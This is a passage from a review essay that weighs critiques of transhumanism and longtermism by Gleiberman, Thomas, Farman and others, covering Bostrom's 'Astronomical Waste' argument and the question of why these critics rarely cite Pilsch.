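Gleiberman also cites Open Philanthropy's grants as evidence. Open Philanthropy gave more than $8.3 million to research on ageing by Irina Conboy at Berkeley, and almost $3 million to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that maps the brain, work that Gleiberman describes as a first step towards digital minds. In 2018 it gave $1.1 million for AI safety research to the roboticist Pieter Abbeel and a colleague. Two years later Abbeel co-founded a company whose robots replace human workers in warehouses.

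Effective altruists would reply that they favour "differential development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect us from them. Gleiberman answers that somebody has to decide which technologies are dangerous and which are protective, and that the movement assumes its own values are the right ones for making that decision. This criticism seems fair. It applies to any funder of research, but few others claim to act for all future generations.

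The Trojan horse claim is harder to accept, because it implies that somebody planned the deception. Hughes's advice shows that some transhumanists wanted to look respectable in 2002, but that was nine years before Effective Altruism took shape, and Hughes did not found it. Shared thinkers and arguments could have produced the same agenda without a plan. Some members surely joined to fund bed nets and later changed their minds. Yudkowsky also fits this account poorly. Gleiberman places him among the thinkers around whom the movement formed, yet he wants AI research halted indefinitely, which would work against building AGI.

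Pilsch had noticed the same search for respectability, and thought it "domesticated" transhumanism by removing the strangest ideas. Gleiberman thinks those ideas survived and only the justification changed. Gleiberman seems to be right about the technology, since longtermists still write about digital minds and settling other galaxies. But Pilsch mainly regretted the loss of a new philosophy and social order, and nothing in Gleiberman's evidence suggests that longtermists have brought those back.

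### The cost of one second's delay

Much of this dispute goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which Gleiberman quotes at length. Bostrom calculates that more than 10²⁹ additional people would live if our descendants took one second less to settle the local supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. That is over ten billion billion additional lives for each person alive today.

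Bostrom says that for a standard utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being, "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. He defines this as the risk that something will wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He puts reducing this risk ahead of speeding up technology, which his argument up to this point might seem to favor above almost everything else. He reasons that our descendants might never settle the galaxies, and that losing the whole future is far worse than starting it late.

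Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the supercluster could support the same number of people for a billion years. Each year of delay would then lose one billionth of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain one hundredth of the total, enough to justify a delay of ten million years. On the same assumptions, a thousand-year pause in AI research would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a million.

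The argument is therefore a poor reason to race to build AGI. To justify helping to build it quickly, longtermists need another premise, such as that less careful people will otherwise build it first. Gleiberman reports that effective altruists say this.

However, the argument does rule out giving up the technology for good. If existential risk includes anything that permanently limits our potential, a peaceful world that never leaves Earth counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom has said it would be a huge tragedy if nobody ever developed machine intelligence. In 2018 Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI, compared never building AGI to being wiped out by it. So a person can want to halt AI research today and still share the goal Gleiberman objects to.

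Gleiberman also finds a contradiction here. Bostrom says that superintelligent AI will arrive unless a disaster destroys us first, but he worries that it might never arrive. These statements are compatible if a disaster is the only thing that could prevent it. But people might decide not to build it, and calling it inevitable discourages them from considering that option.

Bostrom's figure of 10²⁹ lives matters only to people who think it is a loss when a person is never born, and many people don't think so. Bostrom himself states the conclusion conditionally, for those who want to maximize the expected number of worthwhile lives.

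Gleiberman also objects that speculation about remote possibilities draws policymakers' limited time and money away from more immediate problems. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann uses the term "speculative ethics" for a slide from "if" to "then", in which a writer imagines a remote possibility and then treats it as something we must prepare for now. Gleiberman's example is Bostrom's statement in 2003 that nobody had grounds to dismiss the possibility of machines cleverer than humans within fifty years. Gleiberman paraphrases this as saying that we should plan as if they will arrive. But Bostrom said only that the possibility "merits serious attention", and people can take a possibility seriously without expecting it to happen, as they do when they insure their houses against fire. Halfway through the fifty years, with AI already proving new theorems, his statement looks sensible. The concern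 about attention is still reasonable, but this example doesn't support it well.

### The logic of capitalism

Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, focuses more on how transhumanists think than on who founded which organisation. He argues that they treat life as a set of problems for engineers to solve, see technology as a tool that people can turn to any purpose, and prefer what they can measure. The movement's three main aims are very long life, superintelligence and "super-wellbeing". The last gets the least attention, and Thomas points out that it is also the vaguest.

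Thomas finds the same instrumental habit in advanced capitalism. In his main argument, he asks whether anyone in the present economy could realize the values that transhumanists profess. Max More and Natasha Vita-More say that transhumanism needs "inclusivity, plurality, and continuous questioning of our knowledge". Thomas argues that what he calls Data Totalitarianism would prevent the questioning of knowledge, Transcendent Conformity would reduce plurality, and Systemic Dehumanization would make inclusivity unlikely.

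Pilsch hoped that a being who kept overcoming itself would undermine capitalism, but he didn't resolve the problem that it might just keep buying upgrades. Thomas gives a reason to expect that it would keep buying them. Transhumanists, especially the libertarians, leave enhancement to individual choice under the principle of "morphological freedom", the right to change one's body or to refuse. The individual then bears the blame if the choice turns out badly, and nobody has to ask who could afford to choose or what pressure they were under.

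Thomas's claim that the instrumental attitude reflects capitalism seems weaker. His later article, *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, names two socialist scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, as forerunners of transhumanism. An encyclopedia entry on transhumanism by the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) reports Anya Bernstein's research on Russian transhumanists, who draw on Cosmism and Soviet utopianism and are more collective in outlook than American libertarians. People can evidently want to re-engineer humanity without being capitalists. But Thomas's argument about what would happen to transhumanist values under present conditions does not depend on his claim about the attitude's origins.

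The later article concerns a new division in politics. In 1973 FM-2030 proposed replacing left and right with "up", for people who accept no human limit as permanent. Thomas objects that a person without any limits would have no situation, and so no politics. He finds three themes in what "up" thinking has become among technology billionaires, who rank people by intelligence, dream of escape to space or to private territories with their own laws, and use the vast scale of the future to make present suffering look small. One example of the ranking comes from the writer Elise Bohan, who expects AI to automate most jobs and, in Thomas's account, proposes better drugs and virtual worlds for the people left behind, in place of redistribution.

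Thomas returns to Bostrom to discuss scale. He reports Bostrom's claim that we waste 10²⁹ potential lives every second, but leaves out Bostrom's conclusion that reducing risk comes first. The omission makes Bostrom sound like an effective accelerationist, though Thomas notes elsewhere in the article that accelerationists dismiss longtermists as doomers. Thomas's main complaint still applies when the conclusion is included. If only the survival of civilization counts for much, then a war or a famine that kills millions but leaves the long-term future intact will seem minor.

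Thomas also connects these ideas to the authoritarian right. Peter Thiel, for example, has been a patron of Curtis Yarvin, who wants to replace democracies with private states run by chief executives. Thiel's patronage shows what one powerful investor likes, but not that transhumanism leads to authoritarian politics. Thomas writes that the authoritarian right has embraced "up" thinking "parasitically", which suggests that the two are separable.

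### Who cites Pilsch

Thomas and Pilsch disagree about Max More's word "extropia". Pilsch reads it as a goal that always recedes, and so as a kind of Utopia in Jameson's sense, while Thomas sees "a linear conception of progress through the amassing of knowledge and power". Thomas's reading fits More's own list of longer lives and greater intelligence somewhat better. But he does not argue against Pilsch's reading, and neither the book nor the article lists Pilsch in its references.

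These later critics rarely use Pilsch directly. Gleiberman does not cite him either, even where his work would have been useful. To explain how a picture of the future can change the present, Gleiberman draws on the sociologist Ruth Levitas, who treats utopia as a method of working towards a goal. This is close to the Utopia that Pilsch took from Jameson, but Pilsch welcomed its effect on the present because it opens up alternatives, while Gleiberman fears that one group's picture will crowd out everyone else's.

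Farman covers much of the same history as Pilsch, including the idea that the body is information, but relies on other scholars such as Katherine Hayles and Andrew Pickering. Farman's conclusion, that transhumanists value only the kinds of intelligence a computer can express, closely resembles Pilsch's objection to Kurzweil's calculating rock. Farman's references do not include Pilsch, although the University of Minnesota Press published both Pilsch's book and Farman's study of technological immortality.

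Farman's entry also contains two details relevant to the argument about eugenics. When Robert Ettinger adopted the word "transhuman" in 1972, he did not refer to Julian Huxley, though he wrote several pages about Huxley's brother Aldous. This counts against a direct line from Julian Huxley to the organised movement, but Ettinger could still have absorbed the idea from someone else. In his 1957 essay, Julian Huxley called for "techniques of spiritual development" and did not mention machines, which puts him closer to Pilsch's mystics than to Kurzweil.

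Grillmayr (2026), in *Science-Fiction-Futurologien*, a German study of science fiction and futures research, approaches a subject close to Pilsch's by comparing short stories with the scenarios that professional planners write. Planners always produce several scenarios for readers to weigh against one another, whereas evolutionary futurism presents a single future as unavoidable. Pilsch appears in neither the book's bibliography nor its index.

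Some of the critics do use one another's work. Thomas cites Gebru and Torres on eugenics, and he quotes Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) for the claim that radical longtermism may be the most influential ideology most people have never heard of. He also thanks Torres, among others, for responding to his research. Gleiberman cites an article by Gebru on the harms that followed OpenAI's products. Pilsch may be absent simply because he worked in a different field, rhetoric and literature, and wrote before longtermism had a name. He also had a different purpose, which was to rescue a way of arguing that these critics mostly want people to distrust.
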